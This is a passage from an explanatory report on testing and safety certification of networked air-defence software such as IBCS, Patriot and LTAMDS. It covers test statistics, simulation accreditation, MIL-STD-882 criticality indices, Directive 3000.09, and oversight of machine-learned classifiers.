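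This does not mean that IBCS is likely to fail so often. The formula uses only the number of successes and failures, but engineers also have recordings of each shot. If these show that every interceptor had time and fuel to spare, engineers have good reason to expect success in similar conditions. But as Parnas argued, software can behave quite differently once an input crosses a limit, so a wide margin in one test is weaker evidence about a different kind of attack.

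Flight tests also measure how often a system fails to hit its target, but they provide almost no evidence about how often it would label a friendly aircraft as a missile. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,500 flights. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a new system does better, testers would need about 61,500 flights without a mistaken shot. Tracking exercises with real aircraft can supply some of these flights, and simulation has to supply most of the rest.

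Tests are much better at exposing an unreliable system than at proving that a system is reliable. If IBCS had met its 90 per cent requirement in 2016, the chance of it failing three 72-hour runs in a row would have been 1 in 1,000, so three failures would have been strong evidence that it fell short. To show with 95 per cent confidence that IBCS met the requirement, the Army would have needed 29 runs without a serious failure, or 87 days of operation.

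### What simulation adds

A simulation can provide thousands of useful trials only if they differ in ways that matter. If testers run the same battle 3,000 times with the same software and settings, they learn little more than they would from running it once.

The results also depend on how well the simulation matches reality. Engineers verify that its code does what they intended and validate it by comparing its predictions with real events. An official can then accredit it for a stated purpose. A simulation that predicts cruise missile engagements well may still be unfit for a test against ballistic missiles.

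Suppose 3,000 varied simulated battles contain no failures. If the simulation were perfect, the true failure rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000. But suppose engineers have compared the simulation with only 20 live events, and the real system never failed where the simulation predicted success. By the formula above, the real system could still fail in this way in up to 14 per cent of engagements.

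The real failure rate is at most the sum of the two bounds, about 14 per cent. Confidence in this sum is only about 90 per cent, because either bound could be wrong. Another million simulated battles would hardly reduce the sum, but another 40 live events without a surprise would bring it down to about 5 per cent.

Engineers can often test a simulation better by checking each part separately. For example, they may have thousands of recorded radar echoes to compare with a radar model. But checking parts separately gives much less assurance about how a radar, a network and a launcher behave together, which is the main question in a linked system.

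Poor simulation has already prevented testers from reaching conclusions about air-defence equipment. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* for fiscal year 2024 judged a November 2023 test campaign inadequate for assessing effectiveness because the simulation of LTAMDS, a new Army radar that works through IBCS, was immature and unaccredited.

A year later the Army tested the radar again. This time there was an accreditation, but DOT&E found it "not valid for the test". The test therefore showed nothing about the radar's effectiveness against tactical ballistic missiles or its ability to survive missiles that home in on its signals. Live flights against a few substitute missiles did not fill the gap. The problem may grow because, according to DOT&E, each sensor or weapon added to IBCS needs a simulation that works with the existing ones.

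More encouragingly, a thoroughly checked simulator supplied the last 42 per cent of the missions required in the F-35 fighter's initial operational test, according to DOT&E's *2023 Annual Report*. The report also states that digital targets let Aegis crews practise against aircraft and ballistic missiles at the same time.

Good simulations need people, money and intelligence about enemy weapons. DOT&E reports that recent shipboard electronic-warfare programmes had only two threat models validated by intelligence agencies. The Pentagon also lacks a joint simulation that connects the air-defence systems of all its services. In 2025 DOT&E rejected one test plan and one longer-term test strategy because the programmes had not set aside enough resources to check their simulations.

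### When the software changes

A new software version can fail where an earlier one succeeded. DOT&E (2005) reported that Patriot, which had previously shown it could intercept several targets, missed its targets in tests of later software upgrades. Investigators had not yet established the cause, so the upgrades may not have caused the misses. Even so, commanders could not infer from the earlier successes that the upgraded system worked.

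Nearly all the earlier test evidence should still apply if engineers change only the colour of a menu, but if they change the rules for correlating tracks, testers need to repeat every test that depended on those rules. DOT&E took a strict approach in the 2022 test of IBCS, deciding to use only data from after the software revision to judge how well the integrated defence worked.

Frequent releases make it hard to build a long test record. If the Army released four versions a year and tested each with ten successful shots, it would have 40 successes in a year. But if every version changed the engagement software enough to require new evidence, the bound for the current version would remain 26 per cent.

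Automated laboratory tests can reduce the problem by repeating thousands of old scenarios on each new software version. They are good at catching functions that the new version has broken, but they are less likely to find a fault like the partial timing correction at Dhahran unless one of the old scenarios runs long enough.

Testers must also check that they are testing the software version that units use. In fiscal year 2022, DOT&E found that some systems under test ran different software from the systems in units. Even accurate results from such a test may not apply to the systems in use.

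### Testing after fielding

A commander who expects an attack next year may reasonably prefer a partly tested radar to an old one that cannot detect the threat. Early use also exposes a system to conditions that testers did not think of, and engineers can correct faults before they build hundreds of copies.

The Army plans to send two specially configured LTAMDS radars to Guam in fiscal year 2027, before it finishes testing the production version. According to DOT&E, the 2026 tests that support this decision will leave out cyber attacks and use radars that differ from the production model. DOT&E has already found the radar unreliable and too slow to set up and take down. The crews on Guam may gain better coverage, but they will have to work around these weaknesses.

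Early fielding is easier to justify if commanders know which faults remain and can limit how crews use the system. Early fielding also requires good records. DOT&E wants programmes to build diagnostic tools into their software so that engineers can find problems during normal use. Operating the system in quiet periods can provide evidence about crashes and false tracks, but little about how it would handle a large attack.

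Schedule pressure is a weaker reason to accept incomplete tests. The Army had planned to test the Sentinel A4, another radar, together with the launcher it is mainly meant to support. It then separated the two tests to keep the date of the radar's production decision, although the launcher's test was due to begin only six weeks later at the same place. DOT&E suggested delaying the decision by three months so that soldiers could use both systems together. That delay seems worth accepting for equipment whose main purpose is to share data.

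DOT&E (2011) examined 67 delayed programmes and found that testing alone had delayed only one, although programme managers sometimes blame testing for delays. Fifty-six had performance problems in testing, and eight had trouble carrying out the tests. The figures are old and come from an office defending its own work, but they support the view that tests mostly reveal problems that programmes already have.

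Results from 2025 also suggest that many systems reach testing before they are ready. DOT&E found four of 11 systems effective and three of 13 suitable. Over the previous nine years, it found 53 per cent effective and 48 per cent suitable. The 2025 samples are too small to show a real decline, and they cover all kinds of military equipment.

### Cuts to the test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff to 46 people, about half the previous number, arguing that some of its work was redundant. At the end of September the office still had 173 systems to oversee, nearly four for each remaining post.

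The effect on air-defence testing is not yet clear. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E approved 87 test plans and published 43 reports, but the year was two-thirds over when Hegseth gave the order. DOT&E judged 62 per cent of the tests it evaluated to be adequate, a similar share to earlier years. It plans to study how recent cuts across the Pentagon's testing workforce have affected its expertise.

The services still run most of the tests, so the cuts to DOT&E will not necessarily reduce the number of missile firings. The greater risk is that fewer people outside the services will examine the test plans. DOT&E challenged the Army's plan for the Sentinel A4 and found the LTAMDS accreditation invalid, and both objections required specialists with enough time to study the details. If the cuts weaken this scrutiny, more tests could be judged adequate because a smaller office may find fewer faults.

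## How air-defence software is certified as safe to use

DOT&E reports how a system performed in tests, but other officials decide whether crews may use it. In the United States, these officials issue separate certificates for different risks, so a system can receive every certificate it needs before anyone has examined the network it will join.

### Who approves what

| Approval | What it covers | Who grants it in the United States |
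|---|---|---|
| Weapon and software safety | Accidental death, injury or damage | The programme manager for lower risks and more senior acquisition officials for higher ones, usually after a service safety board has reviewed the system |
| Interoperability | Correct exchange of data with other systems | The Joint Interoperability Test Command |
| Cybersecurity | Permission to connect and run the software | A designated official in the service or agency |
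| Legal review | Whether the weapon is lawful | Lawyers in the service that is acquiring it |
| Policy review of autonomous functions | Whether people keep enough judgement over the use of force | Two under secretaries of defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

Before soldiers receive new equipment, the Army also makes a decision called materiel release, which covers the equipment's safety, suitability and supportability. In 2026 it shortened this process and tied the authority more closely to the executives who run groups of programmes, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery*. The Army says its safety standards are unchanged, but these executives also answer for delivery dates, so they have a reason to accept risks that an outside reviewer might question.

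The United Kingdom relies more on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and environment. Those responsible for the system must show that they have reduced each risk until reducing it further would cost far more than it was worth. If they rely on a crew to reject false hostile labels, they must state in writing that the crew will do so and support that claim.

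A safety case can be badly wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Its writers had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long service record, and they had missed the fire hazard. American programmes also write safety assessments, and British ones use American methods of analysis, so the two countries' approaches differ mainly in emphasis.

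### From a hazard to a criticality index

The main American standard for this work is MIL-STD-882. Its current edition, the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is the 2012 text, 882E, with one set of changes.

Engineers can often estimate how likely a hardware part is to fail. The standard does not use that method for software because software reliability "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware", according to a passage of the standard quoted by LDRA, which sells software-testing tools. Engineers instead combine the severity of the possible harm with the software's degree of control over it.

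A briefing published by NDIA, the National Defense Industrial Association, gives the steps. Engineers start with a hazard, such as an accidental launch, and place the software function in one of five control categories. The category and the severity together give a software criticality index from 1 (most critical) to 5. This matrix comes from another NDIA briefing:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
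|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the "level of rigor", meaning how deeply engineers must analyse and test the function.

| Index | Required work | Risk level if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
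| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, with in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | No work specific to safety | None |

A system can enter service with required safety work unfinished if an official with enough authority accepts the risk. Completing the work does not establish how often the software will fail, so two programs that both meet the requirements for index 1 may have very different failure rates.

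### Classifying a "hostile" recommendation

A function might examine a track and recommend that the crew treat it as hostile. If the recommendation is wrong, a missile could kill a friendly aircrew. Any death counts as catastrophic, so only the control category is open to argument.

In automatic mode, the recommendation leads to a launch unless an operator stops it. Category 1 covers software that acts "without the possibility of predetermined safe detection and intervention by a control entity". This fits a system whose crew has a few seconds and no practical way to check the label. A developer might argue that the operator's veto puts the software in category 2, which allows time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. The required work would be the same, because both categories give an index of 1 for a catastrophic hazard.

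If the software only advises and an operator must press a switch to fire, the wording is more open to interpretation. Category 4 covers information "of a safety-related nature" that operators use in decisions but that "does not require operator action to avoid a mishap". Read literally, this definition covers the advisory software, because the friendly aircraft is safe if the operator does nothing. The index would then fall to 3, and the programme could skip the analysis of design and code.

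The standard's definitions count against that reading. According to an NDIA tutorial, the standard defines "safety-critical" as applying to anything that could cause catastrophic or critical harm, and "safety-related" as applying to lesser harm. A wrong hostile label can kill, so the label is safety-critical information and does not belong in category 4. A developer could reply that the matrix has an entry for category 4 and catastrophic harm, which would be pointless if the two never occurred together. The text is inconsistent here, but the stricter reading follows the definitions.

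Category 3 covers safety-critical information used to make critical decisions. It requires the system to have "several redundant, independent fault tolerant mechanisms" for each hazardous condition. A single operator is at most one such mechanism, and is independent only if they have evidence that the software has not already used. A Patriot crew that sees the same track and the same missing IFF reply as the software is not independent. The nearest remaining category is 2, with an index of 1, the same as in automatic mode.

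Crediting the operator can therefore relax the index from 1 to 2 on the strict reading, or to 3 on the loose one. The evidence on crews does not justify either change by default. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and no direct link to its headquarters, and the operators on *Gettysburg* did not know that their IFF was faulty. But a crew with time and suitable data can catch an error, as the Patriot battery did in 2003 when it checked the second F/A-18C's flight data and held its fire. A fair rule would credit the operator only for a particular display, crew standard and time limit, and only after testers had measured how many false labels crews rejected under those conditions.

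Even then, the credit would rarely apply to Patriot or Aegis. Both systems can fire automatically, and if the same function is used in automatic and non-automatic modes, engineers have to classify it for the more dangerous mode.

If engineers give every function the strictest index, 1, they spread their effort thinly over code that could never cause a launch. They can avoid this by separating the functions that lead to a launch from the rest of the program. The method deals only with accidental harm, while failure to stop an enemy missile is generally a matter for operational testers. A developer could therefore reduce the safety risk by making the software slower to label anything hostile, and the safety analysis might not show that the system had become less able to stop enemy missiles.

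By 2024 a technical group had identified 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E, according to an NDIA briefing, which mentioned a possible new edition, 882F. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that the standard has little detail on how to reduce risks of different levels, and proposes borrowing from a safety standard for cars.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The policy review in the first table comes from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive applies to weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and parts of it also apply to weapons that need an operator to choose the target.

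All these systems must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgement by assessing the surroundings and deciding to switch on a system that then works by itself. Hawley gave less weight to this kind of advance control, as did Bode and Watts.

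The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Testers must have "sufficient confidence" that the system works as expected, stays within the time and area its commander intended, and stops or asks the operator if it cannot stay within those limits. The directive sets no maximum rate of mistaken shots, but it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

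Its rules for displays are more specific. Trained operators must be able to see which actions they have to take and which the system will take, get clear feedback on the system's status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A Patriot console that met these rules might have prevented the 2003 misunderstanding about readying launchers. The rules do not set a test for whether operators understand the display, so a programme could meet them with a clear label that tired crews overlook.

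Many air-defence systems do not need the senior policy review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave very little time to respond or involve too many weapons for people to handle one by one. The exemption includes networked defences in which the weapon is away from what it defends. It covers only "materiel targets", such as missiles, and developers must still test these systems and meet the rules for displays.

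The exemption makes sense for a ship under attack by a dozen missiles, but it depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. The worst accidents began when software or people mistook an aircraft with people aboard for something else. A Patriot battery set to fire only at missiles could qualify for the exemption and still shoot down a Tornado jet that it mistook for a missile.

The directive has been under revision since June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year. As of early December, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

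Congress has also considered writing the rules into law. A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would make the review process a legal requirement and require systems to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would also create a central record of failures and near misses, which researchers would need to compare accidents with uneventful decisions. The House version was less specific, and when Liang wrote, it was unclear whether the Senate text would become law. The draft would give DOT&E a large part in enforcing the rules, but the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds that same year.

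### Why separate certificates do not cover the network

Two systems can each meet their own requirements and still fail together. Suppose a standard lets each radar be misaligned by up to 0.06 degrees. At 100 kilometres, an error of 0.06 degrees moves a track by about 105 metres. The software in the earlier example merges two reports if they are less than 139 metres apart, so each radar passes when testers compare it with a perfectly aligned one. But if one radar is off by 0.06 degrees to the left and the other by the same amount to the right, their reports of the same aircraft are about 209 metres apart. The crew then sees two aircraft instead of one, even though both radars were correctly certified.

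A stricter alignment limit would solve this problem, provided that someone had noticed it. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* added a "system of systems" hazard analysis to find such problems, but a programme does this analysis only if its contract or plan includes it. A programme manager may also have no authority to change another programme's software, as happened with CEC.

Interoperability certification fills part of the gap by checking that systems exchange data correctly, but it does not show that the data is true. If a radar sends a wrong "hostile" label in the correct format and every other unit displays it as sent, the exchange has still worked as required.

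Policy reviews have a similar limit. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that rules about a single weapon may fit poorly when autonomy lies in a network of linked platforms. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself. For IBCS or CEC, this would give reviewers a clear reason to examine the network, but they would also have to decide what counts as part of it, since a radar can join for an hour and then leave.

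### Re-approval after every update

If a programme releases four versions a year and full re-approval takes six months, two versions are always waiting for approval (4 × 0.5), and each version is six months old by the time crews may use it. If a waiting version corrects a dangerous fault, the delay is also a safety risk, as it was at Dhahran.

Reviewing only what has changed in each software update can miss the cumulative effect of small changes. If ten updates each widen a missile-classification limit by 5 per cent, the limit ends up 63 per cent wider (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), but a reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one sees just a 5 per cent change each time.

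Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that need senior review to be reviewed again if their algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those in the version that officials approved. This requirement does not apply to air defences that are exempt from senior review, although their programmes must still watch for changes that call for more testing.

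Recent policy on defences against drones prioritises speed. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum telling officials to reuse other services' approvals and test results, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once lawyers have the necessary information. Officials should also give temporary or conditional approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk.

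Skipping identical reviews saves time without losing evidence, but a problem arises when a drone defence stays the same and its network changes. For example, a new radar might send it tracks with a longer delay, and a reviewer who looked only at the drone defence would find no material change.

The memorandum also changes officials' incentives. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, and a corrected version dated 5 November requires officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. This is reasonable, because an unprotected base is also in danger. But unless officials record the risks of approval as carefully, refusing a doubtful system will take more effort than accepting it. The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer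 as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, states that the policy does not authorise compromising the safety of the public or service members.

### What each remedy can establish

Engineers have several ways to make re-approval faster or to cover more of the network.

| Remedy | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Regression testing (repeating old tests on new software) | The new version still gives the expected results in recorded scenarios | Conditions that nobody recorded |
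| Formal proof | A small component meets its written specification for every input covered by the proof | Whether the specification is right, and what the rest of the system does |
| Runtime limits | The system will not act outside set limits, as its sensors measure them | Wrong measurements, and mistakes within the limits |
| Safety case for the whole network | Which evidence and assumptions each safety claim depends on, across all units | Whether the evidence is good |

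Formal proofs now cover larger programs than the ones Parnas saw proved, which had fewer than 500 lines. In 2009, researchers in Australia published a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of C code. The work took roughly 20 person-years, including the time spent developing tools. An air-defence program with 2 million lines is about 230 times as long, so engineers have to choose which parts to prove.

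The time calculation in Patriot would have been a good candidate for proof. Engineers who tried to prove that the range gate stayed in the right place however long the system ran would have failed, and the failure would have led them to the fault. A proof would have done less to prevent the loss of the F/A-18C, because the software apparently fired as its designers intended.

A runtime limit is a simple check that can block the main program. For example, it could forbid automatic fire at any "ballistic missile" slower than 1,000 metres per second. This would protect a jet flying at 250 metres per second even if the main program mislabelled it as a ballistic missile, and the check could be short enough to prove correct. This limit would not have helped the Tornado, which Patriot classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon whose speed can overlap with an aircraft's. It might also fail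 against a ghost track of the kind Postol described, because the check would use the ghost's false speed.

Only the network safety case deals directly with assumptions that different organisations control. For the Tornado's flight, it would have listed the assumptions that the aircraft's transponder worked, which was the RAF's responsibility, and that the battery had a working link to its headquarters, which was the US Army's. It could also have stated what to do if either assumption failed, such as barring the battery from firing at anything except ballistic missiles until its communications equipment arrived. That rule would have left the battery vulnerable to a real anti-radiation missile, and someone with authority over both forces would have had to accept that risk.

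These methods work best together. A network safety case identifies which failures matter most, engineers can use proofs and runtime limits to guard against some of them, and regression tests check that later versions keep those protections.

### Machine-learned components

MIL-STD-882's most demanding index requires engineers to analyse the code. Even a thorough analysis of a machine-learned classifier's code might not show them which aircraft it will label hostile, because the code may contain no written rule for that decision. They also have to examine the training examples, for instance to check whether these include damaged friendly aircraft with no IFF reply.

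Retraining makes regression testing harder too. Suppose the old and new versions each misclassify 100 of 10,000 test tracks, and 40 of those errors are the same. Both versions are 99 per cent accurate, but the new one has corrected 60 old errors and made 60 new ones. If the new errors are mostly friendly aircraft labelled hostile, the update has made the system more dangerous. Testers therefore need to compare the two versions track by track and count the dangerous errors separately.

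Formal proof is of limited use because nobody can write a complete specification of what a hostile aircraft looks like. Engineers can sometimes prove a narrower property, for example that a small error in measured speed will not change a particular label. Runtime limits are more promising because a conventional program can restrict what a classifier may do without anyone having to explain how the classifier reached its answer.

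Directive 3000.09 requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, where the possible consequences warrant it. It does not specify how much explanation is enough for a learned classifier. A crew might understand the general method without knowing why the classifier assigned a particular label.

Monitoring appears to be a weak point in current projects. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, and four said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, so the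 figures do not show how common these gaps are in air defence. Monitoring matters because a classifier can become less accurate when an enemy introduces a new drone, even if nobody changes the software, and the crew may otherwise be the first to find out.

Engineers can read the conventional code that AI tools write, but they may receive far more of it than they can review carefully. Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 treat such code as unverified and require a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Reviewers are tempted to accept output that has usually been right, much as missile crews are.

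The operator's role may also shrink after a system is approved. In targeting guidance revised in April 2026, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told the reporters that a person remains in the loop for critical decisions. If commanders moved a classifier from advising a crew to starting engagements, a safety analysis that counted the operator as a safeguard would no longer apply, even if the software were unchanged.
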